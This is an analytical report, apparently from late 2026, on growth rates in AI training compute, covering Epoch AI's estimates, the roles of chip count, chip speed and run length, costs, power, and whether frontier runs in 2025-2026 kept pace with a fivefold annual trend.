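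Epoch AI has since changed its estimates for both AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. If GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, then AlphaGo Zero used about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's table of models to September 2025 lists 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, which is about 300 times less, and 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP for AlphaGo Master. The table gives no reason for the change. Leaving out the compute used for simulated games could explain a gap of that size, but this is a guess.

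At the new values, neither model is an outlier. GNMT, a Google translation system from 2016, used ten times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. The figure of 3.3 therefore depends on estimates that Epoch AI no longer publishes, and there is little reason to use it now. The revision also affects the best-known number in OpenAI's analysis, the 300,000-fold rise in compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. In Epoch AI's table, the rise is only about 1,400-fold.

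### Language models catching up

The highest rate in the 2024 study, 9.5 times a year for notable language models, includes catch-up growth as well as growth in the largest training runs. In 2018 most language models were small compared with the largest AI systems, so they could grow quickly just by catching up. GPT-1, released in June 2018, used 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-3 used 17,000 times as much two years later, but that was only 36 times as much as ResNeXt, an image classifier that was the largest run in Epoch AI's table when GPT-1 was released.

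After GPT-3, the largest language models were the frontier models, so their training compute could grow only as fast as the frontier's. Epoch AI dates the change to about June 2020, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021. After that, growth among the ten largest language models slowed to 5.0 times a year. This estimate also depends on how the break is modeled, and a line with a jump gives 6.7 times a year, with an interval of 3.5 to 9.3. Epoch AI therefore said the evidence was consistent with growth of up to sevenfold a year.

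More data have narrowed the range. Epoch AI's dashboard shows training compute growing fivefold a year for the five largest language models since 2020, a total increase of about 10,000-fold. A summary of Epoch AI's findings gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for this rate. Most current statements that training compute grows fivefold a year come from this estimate.

### Extrapolating from GPT-3

Another way to test a growth rate is to project it forward from an old model and compare the result with later models. Epoch AI started from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10^23 FLOP and was released in May 2020, and projected training compute to the release dates of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023. The compute in the last two rows is calculated from growth rates that Epoch AI published, which were fitted only to models released before GPT-3.

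| Growth per year | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 4× | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 5× | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| 3.2× (notable models before GPT-3) | 0.8 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 6.9× (ten largest before GPT-3) | 7 × 10^25 | 27 × 10^25 |

The training compute of both GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra falls between the values projected from growth of four and five times a year. This is more a consistency check than a prediction, because both are among the models Epoch AI used to derive those rates. The check also depends on a single starting point and on an estimate for GPT-4 that Epoch AI grades as Speculative.

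The last two rows are closer to a real forecast. In mid-2020, a forecast based only on the largest models would have projected 6.9-fold growth a year and overestimated Gemini Ultra's training compute about fivefold, while one based on all notable models would have underestimated it by a factor of nearly three. The actual figure fell between the two forecasts, but they differed by a factor of 15. We would expect the overestimate if frontier growth slowed around 2018 and the fit included the faster years before then.

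### How a fit can reach six, or two

*Historical Baseline* (2026), an analysis of Epoch AI's data dated 2 May 2026, obtained a growth rate of 5.97 times a year from a fit starting in 2018. That is odd if growth slowed to about 4.2 times a year after 2018. An automated pipeline produced the analysis, which names no author and shows no sign of having been reviewed. It is useful mainly because it applied several selection rules to the same data.

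| Models released since 2018 | Number | Growth per year | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models with a compute estimate | 370 | 6.30× | 0.50 |
| Ten largest of the preceding 12 months | 113 | 5.97× | 0.84 |
| Largest per organisation and calendar year | 264 | 6.38× | 0.46 |
| At least 10^23 FLOP | 137 | 2.00× | 0.30 |

R² is the fraction of the variation in the logarithm of compute that the line accounts for. It is highest for the ten largest models, so *Historical Baseline* recommends that rule.

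The rule resembles Epoch AI's but is easier to pass. Epoch AI compares each new model with every earlier one, while *Historical Baseline* compares it only with models from the preceding year. Much smaller models therefore qualify in a year with few large runs, such as 2018. In Epoch AI's table, eleven models from 2018 pass the *Historical Baseline* rule, and six of them used less than 10^20 FLOP. Only two models from 2018 pass Epoch AI's rule.

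The table can be used to check how much this matters. The growth rates below come from fitting a line to the models up to September 2025 that pass each rule.

| Rule | Since 2018 | Since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest of the preceding 12 months | 6.5× (112 models) | 5.3× (82 models) |
| Ten largest of all time at release | 4.8× (79 models) | 5.1× (64 models) |

The trailing-year rule selects almost the same number of models as *Historical Baseline* and gives a similar rate. The rate of 5.97 is probably lower than 6.5 because it includes releases up to early 2026, and *Historical Baseline* notes that the two 2026 models with known compute lie well below its line. So 5.97 seems to be calculated correctly, but much of the difference from 5 comes from small models at the start of the period, and from 2020 on the two rules give nearly the same result.

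The yearly averages show how unusual 2018 was. The ten largest models of 2018 in Epoch AI's table used a geometric mean of about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, and the ten largest of 2019 used 2.3 × 10^22, about 180 times as much. The average barely changed in 2020. A line through these averages rises 5.3-fold a year if it starts in 2018, but only 4.0-fold if it starts in 2019.

Errors in single estimates matter much less. Suppose Grok 4, the last model to pass the all-time rule in the table, used ten times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates. Correcting the estimate would raise the growth rate since 2018 from 4.8 to 5.0 times a year.

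The rate of 2.0 has a different cause, which is how the models were selected. Epoch AI calls models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP large-scale models, a fixed threshold that also appears in some regulation. A growth rate fitted to these models understates growth at the frontier, because the threshold removes the small models from every year while the largest keep growing. Suppose that each year's models are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between the threshold and the largest run. If the largest run grows fivefold in a year, the middle of the range moves up only half as far on that scale, which is a factor of √5, or about 2.2. A fit to these models would therefore show growth of 2.2 times a year. *Historical Baseline* itself attributes its 2.0 to the selection rule and not to slow growth.

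It reports a similar rate, 2.1 times a year, for its top-ten rule since 1950. That rate averages slow growth before 2010 with fast growth since, so it doesn't match the growth in either period.

### Which rate to use

The best rate for comparisons with the world's supply of AI chips is fivefold a year, with a range of four to six. It is based on the models that now make up the frontier, and its data start after language models had caught up and after most of the likely dates for the break. A comparison that covers all types of AI system and a longer period can use Epoch AI's rate of 4.2-fold a year from 2018, or 4.8-fold if the break was a jump. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, a frontier run's share of the supply grows 1.6- to 2.4-fold a year across the four-to-six range.

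The rate for notable models, 4.1 to 4.7 times a year, suits questions about how much compute a typical well-known model uses, but it suits the frontier less well because a notable model can be small. The 5.3 for the ten largest since 2010 is a fair summary of the deep learning era, but projecting it forward would carry over the faster growth from before 2018. Neither 9.5 nor 5.97 should be projected forward either, because the first includes language models' one-time catch-up with the frontier and the second depends on the low starting point of 2018.

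Forecasts of how many models will exceed a regulatory threshold depend on the growth rate of training compute, how many models developers release each year, and how widely those models differ in size.

Even the frontier rate describes a group of models, while the frontier-run share depends on the single largest run. The largest run grows at the same rate as the group only if its relative lead stays about the same. Epoch AI advised against fitting a trend to record-setting runs alone, because a few expensive projects can dominate the fit. From GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra, the record for training compute grew about 4.3-fold a year, somewhat slower than the fivefold trend.

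## More chips, faster chips and longer runs

A developer can put more compute into a training run by using more chips, using faster chips or running them for longer. Epoch AI fitted a separate growth rate to each of these factors for frontier models released since 2018, meaning those among the ten largest at release. Each factor's share of the growth in training compute is the logarithm of its growth rate divided by the sum of all three logarithms.

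| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Orders of magnitude per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 0.23 | 41% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 0.15 | 27% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 0.18 | 33% |
| Product | 3.65× | | 0.56 | |

After six years at these rates, a frontier run would use 23 times as many chips, each 8 times as fast, for 13 times as long. Among the five largest models, the number of chips accounts for a larger share of the growth, about 48%.

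The product, 3.65, is lower than the 4.17-fold annual growth that Epoch AI found by fitting a line directly to training compute, because some data are missing. If a developer names its chips but not how many it used, the model is included in the trend for chip speed but not the trend for chip numbers, so each rate describes a slightly different group of models. Epoch AI also multiplied the three quantities for each model that had all of them and fitted a line to the results. This gave growth of 4.27-fold a year, which is not statistically significantly different from 4.17.

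Epoch AI left out utilisation because only 22 of the models had an estimate. Among those, it rose about 1.1-fold a year, which would account for 7% of the growth. Utilisation can't contribute much for long, because a run that already achieves 40% of peak speed could become at most 2.5 times faster.

### More chips

Training splits well across chips, since each chip can process a different part of the data or hold a different part of the model. The chips need buildings and electricity, so a run at a single site can use no more chips than the largest data centre can house and power.

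That limit has risen quickly. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site had grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. It rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents to 760,000 in May 2026. By November, Epoch AI estimated the record at 1.5 million, held by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. At 40% utilisation, a site of that size could supply the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra in about 18 days, so developers have room to use more chips per run.

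The record may grow more slowly from here. The largest site in Epoch AI's data on planned construction is Meta's Hyperion, which is expected to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. That would be about 2.2-fold growth a year from Colossus 2. Very large data centres take about two years to build, so a site not yet started is unlikely to be larger than Hyperion by then. Developers could also spread one run across several sites, which Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* suggests as a way around the difficulty of delivering enough power to one place.

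### Faster chips

According to Cottier and colleagues, the peak 16-bit speed of Nvidia's leading chips rose from 19 trillion FLOP/s for the P100 in 2016 to 125 trillion for the V100 in 2018 and 312 trillion for the A100 in 2020. The H100 reached 989 trillion in 2022. Speed grew 1.6-fold a year from the V100 to the H100, compared with 1.41-fold for the chips that frontier developers used. Epoch AI also gets 1.6 if its analysis starts in 2017 instead of 2018, perhaps because of the unusually large jump from the P100 to the V100.

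Part of the gain came from using numbers with fewer bits, which take less circuitry to multiply. Epoch AI attributes an eightfold improvement over ten years to lower precision. These gains will eventually run out, because a number can't have fewer than one bit and training becomes less accurate well before that.

### Longer runs

Long runs are hard to keep going because chips fail. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) mentions a logbook in which Meta's engineers reported that they could not train for more than one or two days at a time on 128 servers. By 2024, Meta lost less than a tenth of its training time on Llama 3.1 405B to interruptions, even though that run used far more chips. Better recovery from failures probably helped make runs of several months practical.

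Training time has the least certain growth rate of the three. The table gives 1.53-fold a year, but Epoch AI found 1.4-fold (1.3 to 1.5) for 38 frontier language models since 2020. In its analysis of power use, Epoch AI mentions a fourfold increase over ten years, or 1.15-fold a year. The studies cover different models and periods, but the slower rates suggest that 1.53 may overstate the long-term trend.

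Training time also has an economic limit, which Sevilla and colleagues derived by imagining a developer with a fixed budget and a fixed deadline. Starting early leaves more time for training. Starting late lets the developer buy better chips and use better algorithms. A run that lasts L years uses chips and algorithms from L years before the deadline, so:

effective compute per dollar ∝ L × e^(−gL)

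Effective compute here means compute adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, and g is the combined growth rate of chips and algorithms. The expression is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI later estimated that price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, so g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

The next table uses the same formula to compare runs of different lengths that finish on the same day and cost the same.

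| Length of run | Effective compute, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

At the growth rate of 1.4, Epoch AI expected frontier runs to reach 8.6 months in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The 8.6-month limit has an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because nobody knows exactly how fast algorithms improve. The formula would give 12 months if they improved twofold a year and less than 6 months if they improved sixfold. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues got a limit of 1.2 years using an older, lower estimate of algorithmic progress.

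A growing budget is another reason to wait, and adding it to the 2022 calculation shortened the best run length to 6.5 months. Epoch AI left budgets out of its later estimate because a developer can add newly bought chips during a run. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added an equation for that case, assuming that the algorithms stay fixed from the start. Using the later estimates for chips and algorithms, and assuming that hardware spending grows 2.5-fold a year, the equation gives just under seven months. The limit could therefore be shorter than nine months.

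### Do developers choose run lengths this way?

Developers probably don't trade training time against chip quality in this way. *Empirical Evidence Against the Longest Training Run*, a study from a mentorship programme between Epoch AI and Harvard students, tested the argument on 95 training runs. The chips were on average 2.5 years out of date, which roughly halved the compute developers got per dollar. If developers were making this trade-off, longer runs within a given year should have used less cost-effective chips, but they generally didn't. People from EleutherAI, an open-source research group, also told the study's author that progress was too unpredictable to plan around.

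But most of these objections are reasons for developers to finish sooner. Developers can rent chips, or use their own for other work after a run, so a short run on many chips wastes less money than the formula implies. In a reply to the study, an Epoch AI researcher said developers mainly weigh further improvement against the disadvantage of releasing a model late. Even a small disadvantage could matter, because extending a run from 6 months to 8.6 adds only 6% to effective compute, as the table shows.

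The stronger objection is that developers can add some new algorithms midway through a run, while the formula assumes they can't. Algorithms account for most of the limit, since threefold algorithmic progress would give a best length of 11 months even if chips stopped improving. A developer can also resume training an older model with newer methods. Epoch AI includes the original training in the new model's total, so the recorded compute could keep rising through longer training even if no single stage lasts more than nine months.

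The longest run in the study took six months and dates from 2019. This is consistent with a limit of around nine months, but also with many other explanations. The limit gives reason to doubt that run length can keep growing 1.4- or 1.5-fold a year, but it is less useful for predicting the month growth will stop.

### Growth without longer runs

If training time stops rising, the growth that remains is the old rate divided by the growth in training time.

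| Starting estimate | Growth now | Growth in training time | Growth that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the three factors | 3.65× | 1.53× | 2.4× |
| Fit for all frontier models since 2018 | 4.2× | 1.53× | 2.7× |
| Fit for frontier language models since 2020 | 5× | 1.4× | 3.6× |

The lowest result has some independent support. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI clusters doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5-fold a year. A cluster's performance depends on the number and speed of its chips, not on how long a run lasts, so it should grow about as fast as those two factors combined.

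If training runs stopped getting longer, developers would have to increase the number of chips per run about 3.5-fold a year, rather than about 2.5-fold, to keep training compute growing fivefold a year. This assumes that chip speed grows at the rate in Epoch AI's decomposition. Developers could sustain the faster growth in chip numbers for a while by giving each run a larger part of a data centre or by connecting several sites.

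### What the growth cost

The hardware cost of a run can be stated as an acquisition cost, which is the price of all the chips and equipment, or as an amortised cost, which is only the value they lose during the run, since the developer can use them again afterwards. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) assumes that hardware loses about 28% of its value a year as better chips appear. At that rate, a 90-day run on equipment worth $100 million would cost about $8 million, plus electricity. For GPT-4, the paper estimates an acquisition cost of $800 million and an amortised cost, including energy, of $40 million.

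"The rising costs of training frontier AI models" estimates that the amortised cost of training frontier models grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (2.0 to 2.9), based on 41 models released up to the end of 2023. Using cloud rental prices roughly doubled the estimated cost per run but gave almost the same growth rate, 2.5-fold a year. Both rates are close to the growth in chip-hours in Epoch AI's decomposition, 2.6-fold a year (1.69 × 1.53). Spending rose mostly because developers used more chips for longer, while the compute from each chip-hour also increased.

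Longer runs raise the amortised cost but not the acquisition cost, so a developer can get more compute from the same purchase. If run length stops growing, faster growth in the number of chips would require more money up front.

Epoch AI's dashboard now gives 3.5-fold annual growth in training costs. This figure appears alongside the fivefold annual growth in compute for frontier language models since 2020, so the two probably cover the same models. Cottier and colleagues included every kind of AI system and started in 2016. They also had to estimate what Google pays for its own chips, called TPUs, because Google doesn't sell them. Without models trained on TPUs, their growth rate rises to 3.0-fold a year, with an interval of 2.4 to 3.7 that includes 3.5. The choice of models could therefore explain the difference without any recent acceleration in spending.

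The most expensive runs since GPT-4 fit the lower rate better. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg finds that the record cost in Epoch AI's database had risen roughly tenfold by July 2026. A tenfold rise from $40 million gives a record of about $400 million and growth of only twofold a year. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have brought the record to about $740 million, and 3.5-fold to $2.6 billion. More expensive runs may be missing from the database, but 3.5-fold growth is a doubtful basis for projecting the cost of the largest run.

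### Power per run

The power needed for a frontier training run has grown 2.1-fold a year (1.9 to 2.2), according to Epoch AI's analysis of 45 models released since 2010. Most of the increase comes from using more chips, because the power draw of each chip rises only a few per cent a year.

| Model | Release | Training compute | Power during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.8 megawatts |
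| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 19 megawatts |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 110 megawatts |

Training compute rose about 1,100-fold from GPT-3 to xAI's Grok 3, while the power used for training rose only 23-fold. Epoch AI attributes the slower growth of power over the past ten years to a 12-fold improvement in hardware efficiency, the eightfold gain from lower precision and the fourfold increase in run length. Together these reduced the power needed for a given amount of training compute almost 400-fold, or 1.8-fold a year. A longer run uses more energy but doesn't need a larger power supply, so if runs stopped getting longer, power would also have to grow faster to support the same growth in compute.

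If the power used by frontier training runs keeps growing 2.1-fold a year from Grok 3's level, a single run would need a gigawatt in early 2028, about as much as a million US homes. The largest data centres have been growing at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold growth a year.

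### Which factors raise a run's share of supply

More chips per run and longer runs take a larger share of the world's chip-hours, unless the number of chips in the world grows just as fast. Faster chips increase the compute of a run, but other buyers get them too, so they also increase the total supply. If chips improve at the same rate everywhere, the improvement doesn't change frontier runs' share of the total.

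If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year and faster chips contribute a factor of 1.41, as they do for frontier runs, the number of chips grows 1.8-fold a year. The chip-hours of a frontier run grow 2.6-fold, so its share of the total rises about 1.5-fold each year. Without longer runs, its chip-hours would grow only 1.7-fold and its share would stay roughly level. For language models, whose training compute grows fivefold a year, the share would still grow 1.4-fold a year without longer runs, instead of doubling.

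Llama 3.1 405B occupied its chips for about 78 days, or 21% of a year. A run at the 8.6-month limit would occupy them for 72% of a year, so lengthening a run like Llama's could increase its share of the total supply of AI compute at most 3.4-fold. Any further increase would have to come from using a larger fraction of the world's chips.

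## Whether the trend held in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and came out in March 2023. If the largest run had grown fivefold a year from there, it would have reached about 8 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026:

2 × 10^25 × 5^3.75 ≈ 8.4 × 10^27

The largest publicly estimated run is about a ninth of that. In mid-2026 the largest run in Epoch AI's data was still xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra has since overtaken it, at an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP in the data Our World in Data publishes.

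| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Fivefold trend from GPT-4 | Estimate as share of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5–4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 80–105% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.6–2 × 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^26 | 15–45% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 8.5 × 10^26 | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | 5.6 × 10^27 | 17% |

The record for training compute kept pace with the trend of fivefold growth a year until Grok 3, then fell below it. The record grew threefold a year over the whole period from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, but only 1.7-fold a year from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra.

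An error in the GPT-4 estimate can't explain the gap, because the gap is larger when the projection starts from GPT-3. An error in the GPT-6 Astra estimate could explain it, but the true figure would have to be six times the estimate. That is outside the threefold margin Epoch AI gives its best-documented estimates, though within the tenfold margin it gives models with important details missing. The gap is less clear at the low end of the published range of growth rates. Fourfold annual growth would have put the largest run of September 2026 at 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP, less than three times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

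In November 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard still put growth at fivefold a year. Growth could nevertheless have slowed recently, because the trend line starts in 2020 and a year or so of new data barely changes its slope. If training compute grew fivefold a year until mid-2025 and 1.7-fold a year after that, a straight line fitted on a log scale to evenly spaced models up to November 2026 would still rise about 4.5-fold a year, within Epoch AI's interval of four to six.

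### Grok 4

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million and took 246 million H100-hours, eight times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch based these figures on what xAI had revealed about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. The uncertainty is large because xAI's public statements are often vague.

Much of the increase in training compute over Grok 3 came from reinforcement learning. xAI suggested in its launch presentation, somewhat ambiguously, that Grok 4 used the same amount of compute for pretraining as Grok 3 and about as much again for reinforcement learning.

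The estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 is harder to trust than the figure of 246 million H100-hours. At the H100's 16-bit peak, those hours allow for 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so the estimate implies 57% utilisation. That is above the usual 30–50%, and reinforcement learning tends to achieve lower utilisation than pretraining. At 40%, Grok 4 would have used 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the same as the lower estimate for Grok 3. If xAI used 8-bit arithmetic for most of the run, the original estimate would require only 28% utilisation, which would resolve the discrepancy.

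### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of large models gives GPT-4.5 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times as much as GPT-4. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* puts its pretraining at ten times GPT-4's, or about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The higher figure seems more likely. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the team was aiming for another tenfold jump and had to train across several clusters because no single one had enough compute. Epoch AI has also used $200 million as a rough cost for GPT-4.5's pretraining, which would buy about 2 × 10^26 FLOP at Grok 4's price per FLOP.

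Then OpenAI went smaller. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was probably the first main GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Earlier generations had each used around 100 times as much as the last. On that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

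Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the training that follows. Around September 2024, new reinforcement learning methods made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. When post-training is 1% of a run, tripling it increases the run's total compute by only 2%. Epoch AI estimates that these methods cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of performance roughly tenfold, though the data were limited and the reduction varies by benchmark.

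OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the experimental compute and perhaps the training data to do this well, while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You of Epoch AI suggests in the publication Transformer that OpenAI saw it as a disaster that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

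Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's overall R&D compute budget rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, based on projections of the company's spending. Much more of that money went to experiments than to GPT-5's final training run.

This way of saving compute has a limit. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months. Once the two are equal, tripling post-training compute doubles the total for the run. Grok 4 seems to have used about as much compute for post-training as for pretraining by July 2025.

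Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is consistent with that. Growth resumed after GPT-5, but if GPT-4.5 used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the compute used in OpenAI's largest training run grew only about 2.7-fold a year between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which is slower than the earlier rate.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people generally overestimate how much compute the company uses to train Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10^26 FLOP, some well below. The models below that level include some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Faisal reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) that Kaplan repeated the statement in his own post the same day.

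The limit covers reinforcement learning and other post-training as well as pretraining, according to a clarification from McCandlish cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. It is less clear whether the total includes the compute that a larger Claude model used to generate training text for a smaller one. That compute would count under the EU's guidelines.

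A limit of 10^26 FLOP is only five times the estimate for GPT-4. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would have passed that limit in March 2024. Anthropic was therefore advancing the capability frontier in 2026 with runs that would have been unremarkable in size two years earlier.

Anthropic gave an upper limit on training compute for most of its models, so some may have exceeded it, and gave no figure for any particular model. Vladimir Nesov, a forum member who estimates the sizes of AI models, notes in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP without contradicting the statement. Nesov thinks Claude Opus 5.5 probably also used more than 10^26 FLOP.

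Nesov has halved his guess for the compute used by the early Opus 4 models, from about 50,000 H100s' worth to about 25,000. In the same reply, he uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP as a working figure for Fable 5.0 and guesses 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for a bigger model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. These are one outsider's guesses, but if his figure for Fable is right, it took less training compute than Grok 4.

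The disclosure also casts doubt on older estimates. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 2 × 10^26. The disclosure does not cover that model because Anthropic released it in 2025. But if stronger successors used less than 10^26 FLOP, the true figure is probably near the bottom of the range.

### Could the largest runs be secret?

Developers usually keep training compute confidential for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing even an upper limit had a downside. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list includes 33 models that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP, but it has no figure for eight of them, including Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1 and o3. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also reached that level.

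The gaps are worst for the most capable models. Epoch AI does not infer the compute of reasoning models from their benchmark scores, because these models also use extra compute to answer each question. Even for ordinary models with known compute, Epoch AI found that this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest error, which is the kind McCandlish described, was an estimate 4.6 times too high for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2.

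Developers also have unreleased models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) points out three internal Anthropic models in Kaplan's charts, from August, September and November 2026. The November model is considerably more capable than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. McCandlish's statement covers only released models, so any of the three could have taken far more than 10^26 FLOP to train.

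Hardware limits how large a secret run could be. In May 2026 the largest data centre had 760,000 H100-equivalents. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, it would have taken about 11 months to perform 8.4 × 10^27 FLOP. Colossus 2 could do it in about five and a half months at the size it had reached by November, but it reached that size too late for a run finishing in December. A developer would have needed most of the world's largest site for most of the year, several sites at once, or 8-bit arithmetic. OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5, so such a run isn't impossible.

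A secret run three times the size of GPT-6 Astra's is much more plausible. The largest site in May 2026 could have completed one in under four months. Runs of that size would return the record to a fourfold trend, but not to a fivefold one. However, the only correction from a leading developer so far was downward.

### Has growth slowed?

Known runs fell behind even though developers had enough hardware for larger ones. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates that the largest site at the end of 2025 could perform more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. That is over 4 × 10^26 FLOP a month, so a run the size of Grok 4's would have taken about five weeks. Developers seem to have used the chips for other things.

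Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, also provides evidence of slower growth. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own figures on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) that, except for GPT-4.5, the figures changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

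More pretraining compute normally lowers loss. A nearly flat curve therefore suggests that OpenAI did not greatly increase pretraining compute for most of its models in those years, or that it used its improvements to make them cheaper.

Pretraining loss then began to fall much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note from the AI evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. Larger runs could have caused this, but so could better data or algorithms, and it isn't possible to tell which from the loss figures. Anthropic's smaller runs show that a developer can make large gains without much more compute.

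The measurements have weaknesses. OpenAI tested 13 models on a small set of text from its own codebase, and changes in how models split text into tokens may distort comparisons between older and newer models. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact of the measurement, though the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts it.

Slower growth is the most likely explanation for most of the gap, but it began at different times for different companies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's main models fell behind the fivefold trend soon after GPT-4. xAI kept the record on trend until early 2025 with much larger training runs than its competitors'. The record grew more slowly after that because no developer is known to have made a comparable jump.

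Any future slowdown may be partly deliberate. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on limits tied to pretraining loss. According to Faisal, in late November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI systems improving themselves.

### The largest models and the most capable ones

Epoch AI observed in 2025 that most of the leading models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The largest models' training compute was growing much faster, but those models were often not the best. Epoch AI cites Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which did not clearly outperform smaller competitors.

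Kaplan's post contains the best data on this. Anthropic scores models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Faisal gives the following figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

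GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o1 and o3, but they scored higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140. Post-training produced these gains, and it added little to total compute while it was still a small part of each run.

Anthropic's disclosure extends the pattern to 2026. Some Claude models that advanced the capability frontier were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, while Grok 3 had used an estimated 3.5 to 4.6 × 10^26 the year before. Grok 3 would still have used more even if those estimates were three times too high.

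This separation between size and capability doesn't explain why the record fell behind, since the largest runs could have kept growing whether or not they produced the best models. But it weakens the reason to pay for them, and it makes capability benchmarks poor evidence of secret giant runs, because a leap in scores no longer requires one.

### What a 10^26 FLOP threshold misses

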